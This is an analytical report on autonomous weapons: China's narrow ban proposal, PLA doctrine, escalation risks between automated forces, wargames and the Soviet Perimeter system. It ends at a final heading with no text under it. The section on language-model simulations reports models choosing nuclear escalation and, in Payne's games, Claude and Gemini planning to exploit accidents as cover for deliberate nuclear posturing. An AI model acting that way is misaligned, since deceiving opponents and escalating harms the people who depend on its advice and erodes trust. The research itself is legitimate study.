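Suppose a state builds two drones that search a stretch of coast for missile launchers and attack any they recognise, without human approval. The drones are identical except that one has a radio link that lets an operator watch it and call it back, and the other has no receiver.

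| Feature | Drone that can be recalled | Drone without a receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No | Yes |
| No way to stop it | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it looks for launchers | No, it looks for launchers |
| Learns beyond expectations | No, its software is fixed | No, its software is fixed |

The ban would cover neither. It would cover the drone without a receiver only if engineers deleted its list of targets and let it retrain itself in flight. Hardly any army would want such a drone, because it might attack the army's own troops, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. The ban would probably not cover Russia's V2U either, because its makers train the recognition software before launch.

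China's ban is narrow mainly because it applies only to weapons that have all five features. A lethal weapon with no human control can have or lack each of the other three, which gives eight combinations, and the ban covers one of them. If any one of the three were enough, the ban would cover seven, including the drone without a receiver.

The definition of an acceptable weapon is strict by comparison. The drone without a receiver fails it because nobody can suspend the attack, but that drone is not clearly banned either. The recallable drone meets the definition only while its link works. Taken literally, "at any time" might rule out any attack drone that carries on when jammed. But the paper lets each country choose its own measures for weapons outside the ban, so a government could read the phrase more loosely.

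### China's reasons and its critics

China argues that a weapon can use autonomy in some steps of the kill chain without having indiscriminate effects, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defences and hinder peaceful uses of the technology. It also warns that broadening the discussion will make agreement harder. Its model is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits a single narrow category. In its *Working paper* (2025), China again asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns.

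These are good reasons not to ban all autonomy, but they don't explain why a weapon should need all five features to be banned. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop would still allow reconnaissance drones and missile defences with a working override. It might also cover some homing missiles that armies have used for decades, so China has a point that a ban based on a single feature can cover too much. Requiring two or three features would largely solve this.

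In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako calls China's position "remarkably narrow" and notes that China kept its five-part test throughout the 2025 talks. He thinks the position leaves ample room for weapons with a human on the loop, including many that China is developing. China also abstained in 2025 on a UN resolution urging a treaty. Mako's reading is consistent with the text of China's position, but the text alone cannot establish China's motive.

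Some Chinese military writers see the talks as part of the competition. In *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后*, an article on drones in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, Tu, Song and Yang (2026) wrote that whoever gains the most say over the rules will hold the moral high ground in future military rivalry. Diplomats from other countries may well think the same.

### "Intelligentized" warfare and human control

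Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation in three overlapping stages. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) first acquires modern machines, then connects them through digital networks, and finally uses AI to handle the information and automate weapons and decisions. Chinese writers call the last stage "intelligentized" warfare. Brookings (2020) found that they wrote of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", so searches for the Western term may miss relevant texts.

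Bresnick (2024) reported in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would fight such a war. Outsiders therefore depend on what officers and researchers publish. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found that most concerned faster kill chains. Among the writers reviewed are Gao and Chen, who serve in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They describe a method similar to how a ride-hailing service assigns drivers. The force issues a list of targets in real time, and software compares the available weapons, assigns the strikes and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The passage does not specify whether an officer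 first approves the list, which would keep a human in the loop.

CNA (2026), an American research organisation, found that almost half the Chinese articles on kill chains that it identified reported government or military funding. But governments fund many ideas that their forces never adopt.

Chinese authors also worry about these weapons. Bresnick studied 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. Many authors distrusted the technology and feared that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or hit friendly forces. Some noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation in which it might be used. Others worried that autonomous or cyber weapons might attack nuclear forces or their command systems.

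In the later articles, Wang and colleagues found concern about false outputs, enemy deception and "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the software presents. They found little about escalation or AI acting beyond human control. This does not show that Chinese officers stopped worrying, because Bresnick chose articles that dealt with obstacles, whereas the RAND study drew on many technical journals. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may confine sensitive subjects to classified journals or leave them to civilian experts.

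Tu, Song and Yang, a recent exception, ask whether clear rules exist for handing key steps of the kill chain to algorithms. They warn of disastrous misjudgements and of "black box" decisions that commanders cannot explain, and conclude that algorithms cannot replace humans in the final decision. They also write with some enthusiasm about drones that could lie in wait behind enemy lines and attack without orders. Their examples are foreign weapons, so the article is poor evidence of the PLA's own rules.

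A related debate concerns how much authority officers should have. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily had run at least four articles since 30 July on giving front-line commanders more freedom. In October two authors wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops sought approval "level by level". They proposed widening a unit's authority under sudden threat and narrowing it afterwards, while keeping larger operations under central command. In November two air force researchers praised a practice they saw in Ukraine, where a unit that already has the authority may strike a target inside its assigned area without asking again.

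Mission command gives authority to human subordinates, but a commander could give a drone authority on the same terms. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) finds that proposals for mission command conflict with Beijing's preference for central political control. Leaders who distrust their officers may also distrust software, or they may prefer software because headquarters can write its rules. The PLA has long complained that its officers struggle to judge situations and make decisions independently, which gives it another reason to want help from AI.

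### Displays, tests and deployment

The best-documented Chinese drone swarms are from demonstrations and tests. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, had tested swarm software on real aircraft, and that one operator could control more than 200 drones. The drones divided tasks such as reconnaissance among themselves. An operator who spent 15 seconds approving a target for each of 200 drones would need 50 minutes, so in a fast attack on that scale the operator would have to approve targets in groups or let the drones attack without approval. The report did not show which the PLA would choose.

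In March state television showed Atlas, a system that launches a drone swarm from a ground vehicle, with separate command and support vehicles. The film was presented as a demonstration of the full process. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises a frank assessment from an institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company. CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature, including their ability to regroup after losses or jamming. It is less satisfied with mixed swarms of air, ground and sea vehicles, with tactics against an adapting enemy, and with learning during operations. It complains of "hype" and duplicated projects, and wants more realistic trials. CETC has an interest in promoting its field and in asking for more research money, but it would be unlikely to publish these complaints if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

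Other displays are harder to interpret:

- Footage of the GJ-11, an uncrewed combat aircraft, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter shows that the two can fly in formation. It does not show who would choose the GJ-11's targets.
- In August 2026 state media released film of the air force using three types of drone, including the new GJ-3A.
- A video notice, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), describes army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat, with no mention of autonomy.
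- A Chinese team set a world record with a swarm of underwater drones, which Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, considers more than a gimmick. It was still a performance.

Procurement records bring the evidence slightly closer to deployment. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, not necessarily what it has. Wang and colleagues looked for concrete uses of AI to speed up decisions or coordinate swarms and found only concepts. Their literature review ended in July 2025, before most of these displays, but none of the later films shows a swarm in operational service attacking targets that no human approved.

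### What each side claims about the other

American officials often describe China as less restrained. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the article that quoted Ross Coffman on rivals' automatic weapons, says in a caption that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans, but gives no evidence. SecurityWeek reported in March 2026 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted more autonomy for armed swarms to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". The evidence supports Michael's weaker claim about what China could do, but does not show that China has decided to remove humans from attacks.

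Chinese texts can also sound more secret or authoritative in translation. In February, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that "an internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's emphasis on advanced air warfare. The report was an article that the PLA's newspaper had published the previous September.

Chinese officials and scholars cite American programmes in much the same way. In 2024 three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that once "an individual hegemonic country" widely deployed autonomous weapons, it would have less reason to hold back from intervening abroad. They were describing a possible future, but the fear is reasonable because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war. Tu, Song and Yang cite foreign press reports that the United States had used its LUCAS attack drones in combat. These drones can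 reportedly share information and coordinate, but that does not show that they chose their own targets.

China's defence ministry went further in March 2026. Asked about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, the spokesman Jiang Bin condemned "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and called for human control of all relevant weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that he also warned that the Terminator film could one day come true. But two weeks earlier the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Jiang's criticism therefore overstated American practice, but he could fairly object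 that Parnell's insistence on using AI for "all lawful purposes" kept the option open.

Beijing can also point to American spending plans and policy research. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, cites a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomy working group from $225 million to $55 billion, more than 240 times as much. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for the American defence of Taiwan. The paper is not government policy, but a Chinese planner could quote it as easily as American officials quote PLA Daily.

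There is also some agreement. The Fudan analysis concludes that both countries risk weakened human control and unintended escalation. Another Fudan scholar, Jiang Tianjiao, considers today's language models unsuitable for lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Dario Amodei gave much the same reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

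### How a race could start before deployment

Bresnick found that Chinese experts believe the United States is ahead in military AI, while American experts increasingly fear that China is. Either group can use its belief to argue for moving faster.

The stag hunt described earlier shows how little evidence this might take. In that game, a state keeps human approval if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too. Suppose American analysts start at 60%, and China then displays a swarm that could attack without approval. A careful analyst might reason that a rival planning to keep human approval would hold such a display 80% of the time, because swarms are useful either way, and that a rival planning to drop it would do so 90% of the time. The estimate falls only slightly, to

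(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 57%.

An analyst who assumes the worst might think that a restrained rival would hold the display only 40% of the time. The same calculation then gives a 40% chance that China is restrained, and the United States starts preparing to match it. Chinese analysts see the preparations and may reason in the same way, although neither side has deployed anything. The numbers are invented, but the two analysts differ only in how they read one film. Even the careful analyst would drop below 50% after four such displays if they treated each as separate evidence, which would be a mistake if all four came from the same programme.

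Because fully autonomous weapons take a long time to develop, a state that waits for proof that a rival has deployed them may fall years behind. It therefore develops its own as insurance, but the rival cannot tell whether this is only a precaution or a decision to deploy. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the UN in 2025, called for efforts to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

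### What outsiders cannot know

Outsiders do not know whether the PLA's rules of engagement require an officer to approve every target, what its drones do when they lose their radio link, or who may switch an air defence battery to automatic fire. A Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in each PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. It is not public whether an urgent drone strike counts as a major decision.

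China has accepted a treaty obligation to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako writes that it discloses very little about these reviews. The United States does not publish its decisions on autonomous weapons either, but the directive that governs them is public. Journal articles cannot make up for China's lack of disclosure, because Wang and colleagues often had access only to abstracts, and Bresnick warns that censorship and self-censorship may shape what is published. Investigators took apart V2U drones that fell in Ukraine and learned that Russia had removed the modem. The PLA has not fought a war with its newest drones, so investigators have no comparable wreckage to examine.

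## How a crisis between automated forces could escalate

In peacetime, a state can usually tolerate not seeing its rival's software settings because the two governments have days to resolve a drone's mistake, but in a crisis they may have only minutes. For example, states A and B might both keep armed drones and robot boats in the strait between them and send out more during a dispute over an island. Even if neither government wanted a war, they could still end up in one because leaders have less time to decide, automated systems react to each other, neither side can tell an ordered attack from an error, or striking first looks safer than waiting. No crisis between two largely autonomous forces has happened yet, so the evidence comes from analogies, arithmetic and games.

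### Less time to decide

States A and B are separated by a strait 30 km wide, which drones flying at 50 m/s cross in ten minutes. If A's radar operators need two minutes to rule out an exercise and the regional commander needs three more to contact the capital, ministers have five minutes to discuss a response. If the drones fly twice as fast, ministers have no time, and A's government must decide in advance how to handle an attack. It can let the regional commander decide, let the weapons respond by themselves, or accept that it may lose part of its force before anyone responds. If it delegates to the commander or the weapons, it makes a political decision before it knows what the crisis will be about.

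Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that time pressure also pushes leaders towards fast, intuitive judgement and away from slower, deliberate reasoning, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. But he adds that software could give leaders more time by recognising a launch sooner. If A's software ruled out an exercise in ten seconds instead of two minutes, ministers would have nearly seven minutes instead of five. The effect of automation therefore depends largely on whether a state automates its sensors or its replies.

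Fear of a quick defeat adds to the pressure to act early, because a government that expects to lose within hours has less reason to wait for better information. In remarks reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

### Systems that react to each other

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated trading systems driving each other to a result that their owners did not want. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written by staff of the two US market regulators, describes the chain reaction. Other accounts blame faulty trading systems or deliberate manipulation, but the chain reaction does not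 depend on what started it.

A price can collapse even when every trading program follows its instructions exactly. In the May 6 flash crash, a fund manager was using a program to sell E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then spent three minutes selling what they had bought. Their sales raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 traded, it would sell 4,500, even if the extra trades were only computers passing the same contracts around. The high-frequency traders did roughly that for the next minute and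 a half.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

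A similar chain of events could start in the strait. A's robot boat points its radar at one of B's drones to identify it. B's software classifies the beam as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. A's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and B's nearby drones fire back. Each step follows a rule that a careful officer might have approved, and the sequence could take less than a minute.

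But nobody has the authority to stop both A's and B's weapons, whereas every E-Mini trade passed through one exchange's computers, which could stop all the traders at once. Pausing is also more dangerous for a navy, which may lose ships if it holds fire, than for a trader, who risks little by waiting five seconds. An exchange can cancel trades made at prices far outside the normal range, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract buyers, who help to end the fall, while fighting is more likely to attract reinforcements.

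FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short if major news broke during a crash. Such a brief pause could also be too short in a military crisis, where the loss of a ship would itself be major news.

### What a human pause is worth

Although no outside body can stop both sides, each state can build a pause into its own weapons. To see how much that might help, suppose A's and B's machines meet 200 times a day, and in one encounter in 10,000 a machine attacks when it should not. They meet 6,000 times in 30 days. The chance that no encounter goes wrong is 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 45%.

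What happens next depends on how often an attack draws a reply. If that probability is *r*, an exchange that starts with one attack contains on average

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) attacks.

If automated weapons reply to 90% of attacks, an exchange lasts 10 attacks on average. If requiring an officer to approve each reply cuts that rate to 30%, the average falls to about 1.4.

| | Both sides reply automatically | Only one side pauses | Both sides pause |
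|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply | 0.9 | 0.9 for one side, 0.3 for the other | 0.3 |
| Average attacks in an exchange | 10 | 1.8 or 2.6, depending on who starts | 1.4 |
| Chance of five or more attacks | 66% | 7% | 0.8% |

The middle column matters most to a state whose rival has removed humans from the loop. An exchange continues only if both sides keep striking, so one side can shorten it considerably by pausing, even without an agreement. The pause doesn't have to apply to defence. A's guns can shoot down incoming drones at once while an officer decides whether to strike the base they came from. But if the attack is the start of a real assault, A could lose launchers while it waits. If the assault destroys 2% of them each minute, A would lose about 10% during a five-minute pause.

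All these figures are invented. The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that each carries the same small risk of error. It also assumes that an attack draws at most one reply, that no reply is larger than the attack that provoked it, and that anger over mounting losses does not make a reply more likely.

These assumptions would probably all fail for real forces. Drones running the same software have the same faults, so a bad update could cause twenty wrongful attacks in one afternoon after months with none. An enemy can also try to provoke errors, and ARI warns that opponents will use false inputs and electronic warfare to exploit a force's reliance on autonomy. The error rate would also be hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without a mistake, which would take 150 days at the rate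 in the example.

The result depends most on the assumption of a single reply. If two machines are close enough to answer each attack, and each has a 60% chance of doing so, an attack draws 1.2 replies on average and the exchange tends to grow. It then has about a 56% chance of never dying out by itself. Such a flash war would continue until one side ran out of weapons or somebody intervened.

### Ordered attack or error

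After B's drone sinks A's patrol boat, A has to decide whether B intended the attack. B says that the drone malfunctioned, but B would probably say the same after a deliberate test of A's resolve. The best evidence is the drone's record, which B may hold or which may have burned with the drone. If the drone had no radio link, B's officers may need hours to find out what it did. While they investigate, A puts its forces on alert and B sees the preparations.

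Humans have caused the same confusion. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly triggered US strikes on air defence sites (Lin-Greenberg, 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). President Kennedy held back, but said the United States should attack the sites if they fired on more planes.

A second incident would have been much harder to excuse. A government can order its officers not to shoot again, but a faulty program may repeat its mistake until an engineer finds the fault. In the earlier example, the chance of another independent error within a day is only about 2%, so A could reasonably take a second attack as proof of intent. A would be wrong if the same fault had caused both attacks.

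### The gain from striking first

Even a government that doubts its rival's hostility may attack if waiting looks more dangerous. Let peace cost A nothing, a war that A starts cost it 4, and a war that B starts cost it 10. If *q* is the chance that B is about to attack, waiting has an expected cost of 10*q*. A does better to wait as long as

10*q* < 4, so *q* < 40%.

The threshold depends on the weapons. If A spreads its drones over many sites, so that it would lose only 6 in a surprise attack, it is better off waiting until *q* reaches 67%. If A could destroy nearly all of B's force in one blow, and would therefore lose only 1 by starting the war, it has a reason to attack once *q* passes 10%. B makes the same calculation and knows that A does too, so each government's fear increases the other's.

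Automation could raise or lower the threshold for attacking, because a large swarm parked at three airfields is an easier target than thousands of cheap drones hidden in barns. Leaders also have to act on beliefs about forces that nobody has seen fight. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews the argument that AI could change how states perceive the balance of power and so cause unintended escalation.

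### Why machines might calm a crisis

States often respond mildly when they lose an uncrewed machine. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. Lin-Greenberg cites these incidents, but the Russian ones are only suggestive, because the jet was also Russia's second loss in two months, which could itself explain the harsher response.

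Horowitz points out that algorithms might also reduce the deadly errors people make when they are tired, angry or poorly trained. If a more precise weapon hits the launcher that fired but not the barracks beside it, the other side has fewer deaths to avenge.

An uncrewed weapon does not need to defend itself, which may be its most useful difference from a crewed one. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming at them. Engineers could program an uncrewed launcher to wait another minute despite the risk, or a robot boat never to fire first, and such orders would be much easier to give to a machine than to a frightened crew.

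Horowitz also thinks many warnings assume that armed forces will behave unusually badly. Militaries want weapons that work, test them before use, and dislike giving up control. Leaders usually try to keep their options open in a crisis, which gives them reason to avoid automatic retaliation.

These arguments are strongest when machines attack machines. If B's drone kills the crew of one of A's patrol boats, the fact that B risked none of its own people will not reassure A. Restraint can also invite attacks. If B learns that A's boats never fire first and that A rarely retaliates for losing one, B can destroy them at little risk, and A may then change their settings to allow firing first, without telling anyone.

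### Horowitz on speed and trust

Horowitz has long argued that autonomy's effect on stability depends on how weapons are built and used, not on autonomy alone. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines a talk in which he focused on faster operations and reduced human control over battlefield decisions. In the 2026 article he adds a third factor, how closely people's trust in a system matches its actual performance.

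He expects the relationship between trust and performance to change over a technology's life. Early on, enthusiasm exceeds performance, and overconfident users are prone to automation bias. As the technology improves, this can reverse and leave a "trust gap", in which the system works better than people believe. The aim is calibration, which means that trust matches performance.

If A trusted its boats in the strait too much, it would leave them on automatic and accept their reports of an attack without checking. Its officers might also trust the boats too little, ignore a correct report that B's drones were only passing by, and fire because the drones looked threatening on a screen. High speed makes both mistakes more dangerous because it leaves less time to correct them.

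Horowitz applies this mainly to nuclear forces. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear weapons would survive an attack, for much the same reason that dispersed drones make it safer for A to wait. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim.

His account explains why two careful writers can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, since they may be thinking of different periods in its life. It is less useful to a commander who wants to know which period applies today. Software updates also complicate the sequence, because officers may come to trust a recognition program over two years and then trust it just as much after an update changes how it behaves. Two rivals could easily be at different points in the sequence, with A overconfident in its systems while B hardly trusts its own.

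### Wargames with human players

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of conflict in East Asia. The players represented China, the United States and American allies, all of which had many AI and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves later that year.

In a RAND wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. RAND noted that players used such settings to signal resolve, but this time China only watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see no point in the move, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the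 United States and Japan began hunting its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the conflict's first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. The game ended with the American players considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account puts less emphasis on speed and more on two other factors: the Americans could not understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed low-stakes. It does not identify any specific exchange that machines completed before a person could stop it.

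The study also considered whether humans or machines made the decisions and which of them were in danger. The United States and Japan mostly kept decisions with humans and put machines in danger, which RAND considered the less escalatory arrangement. China relied on machines for many decisions while its sailors were at risk, which RAND considered the most dangerous arrangement. But the United States and Japan lost the initiative, and China largely determined when the conflict escalated. A government that keeps humans in the loop may therefore help to prevent a war but do worse in the confrontation. A single game is limited evidence for this, because it cannot show whether other players, or the same players with only crewed forces, would have acted differently.

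Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft in a scenario involving two invented countries. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three lost a crewed plane with four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical.

All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator". In all seven games, the teams mostly discussed deterrence, reputation and the risk of escalation, but those that had lost a crew spoke with more anger. Two of them also planned to send troops across the border to recover the bodies.

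If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have produced such a perfect split about once in 35 attempts. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions, so he also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths cannot explain the whole difference.

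The games had other limits. The players responded to a script instead of an opponent who could retaliate, and all of them belonged to one country's military or defence establishment. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount. Most importantly for autonomous weapons, the drone was remotely piloted, unarmed and the target of the attack. Neither the games nor the survey tested how officers respond when a rival's machine kills someone and the rival calls it an accident.

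His later work has not filled that gap. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), a report of a talk he gave at Boston University, describes wargames with senior officers that had the same result, but the details and a quotation match the 2022 study, so this is probably the same evidence. In the talk, he gives more attention to a drawback of restraint, which is that leaders may start more confrontations because drones reduce the risks of using force. In the book on which the talk draws, also titled *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), he argues that conflicts become more frequent but less likely to grow.

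Drones make wider clashes rarer only if the lower risk of escalation per incident outweighs any increase in incidents. If the chance that an incident becomes a wider clash falls from 5% with crewed aircraft to 1% with drones, for example, drones must cause fewer than five times as many incidents. RAND's game shows how the two findings can both be true. Each attack on a machine seemed a small step, but the attacks continued until a submarine crew died.

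The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution later ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the resulting study urged Washington to take the lead in writing rules to prevent collisions and escalation between the two countries' vehicles.

### Simulations with language models

Since 2024 researchers have also had language models play the leaders. These experiments concern a different use of AI from autonomous weapons. A language model advising a president would read reports and suggest what the country should do, whereas the software in a drone like Russia's V2U labels objects in pictures. A model's recommendation to escalate is therefore not evidence that a drone will fire by mistake, and even a reliable drone can be used to carry out terrible advice. Both uses could still play a part in the same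 crisis if a model proposed a strike and autonomous weapons carried it out before anyone had thought it over.

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed so much. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, where they chose from a menu of actions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

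Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player learned that this was an accident.

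At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option that an accident escalated to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

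Deadlines seemed to affect the models' behavior a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

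Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubt that the models' dispositions explain such results. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players could propose any move and set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

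They ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's game, theirs had no assigned goals at first and no menu of moves. They say they don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out. Their suspicion about goals is plausible, because Payne's scenarios also pushed the players. In one, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this instruction when it escalated. A human player with the same briefing might have become more aggressive too.

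The accidents in Payne's games are more informative about the problem of telling orders from errors than his count of nuclear strikes. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to use their own accidents to their advantage. Claude wrote in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. Human leaders could reason the same way. If B's drone sinks A's boat by mistake and A backs down, B has a reason to keep quiet about the mistake.

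## Nuclear launch and the Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a backup system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and some describe it as a machine that could launch thousands of warheads by itself. The United States never built an equivalent, so in this case one side's automation did not lead the other to copy it.

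### What Perimeter was for

In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to absorb a nuclear attack before replying to it. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the planners considered launching on warning, before any enemy warhead had exploded, but rejected it. Their radars would have detected the missiles too late, and they expected enough of their own missiles to survive to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

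The surviving missiles would be useless if nobody was left to order their launch. Perimeter used command missiles, which broadcast the launch order directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that US intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in a test of the system on 13 November 1984. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that Perimeter entered service in 1985 and had three duty officers at its controls.

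In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels but launched nothing. By Podvig's account, a reserve command post could then order a launch itself, but only if

- the leaders had already sent the preliminary command;
- the post had confirmation of nuclear explosions;
- it had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

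Such a system could make a crisis safer. A leader who doubted a warning could send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. According to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two former Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said the designers built it for this purpose, to stop hotheads on their own side from launching too early.

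### Whether a person had to decide

Blair wrote that the warheads would launch automatically if the top commanders were dead. RAND also describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that needs no orders from leaders at the time. Podvig writes that nobody knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had, but that Soviet documents suggest a human would make the decision. Some officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that the leaders would switch on in a dangerous period, after telling the United States. The idea got too little support, and the system never operated that way.

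Podvig has the better evidence, but it concerns the Soviet period. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has since said that Perimeter has been improved and still works, but outsiders do not know what changed.

A human decision matters because one event could meet two of the conditions at once. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident in Moscow, the sensors would register it and communication with the leadership might be lost. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident. Officers in a bunker could have reasoned the same way, but a program would allow for an accident only if its designers had anticipated one.

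### Why the United States did not copy it

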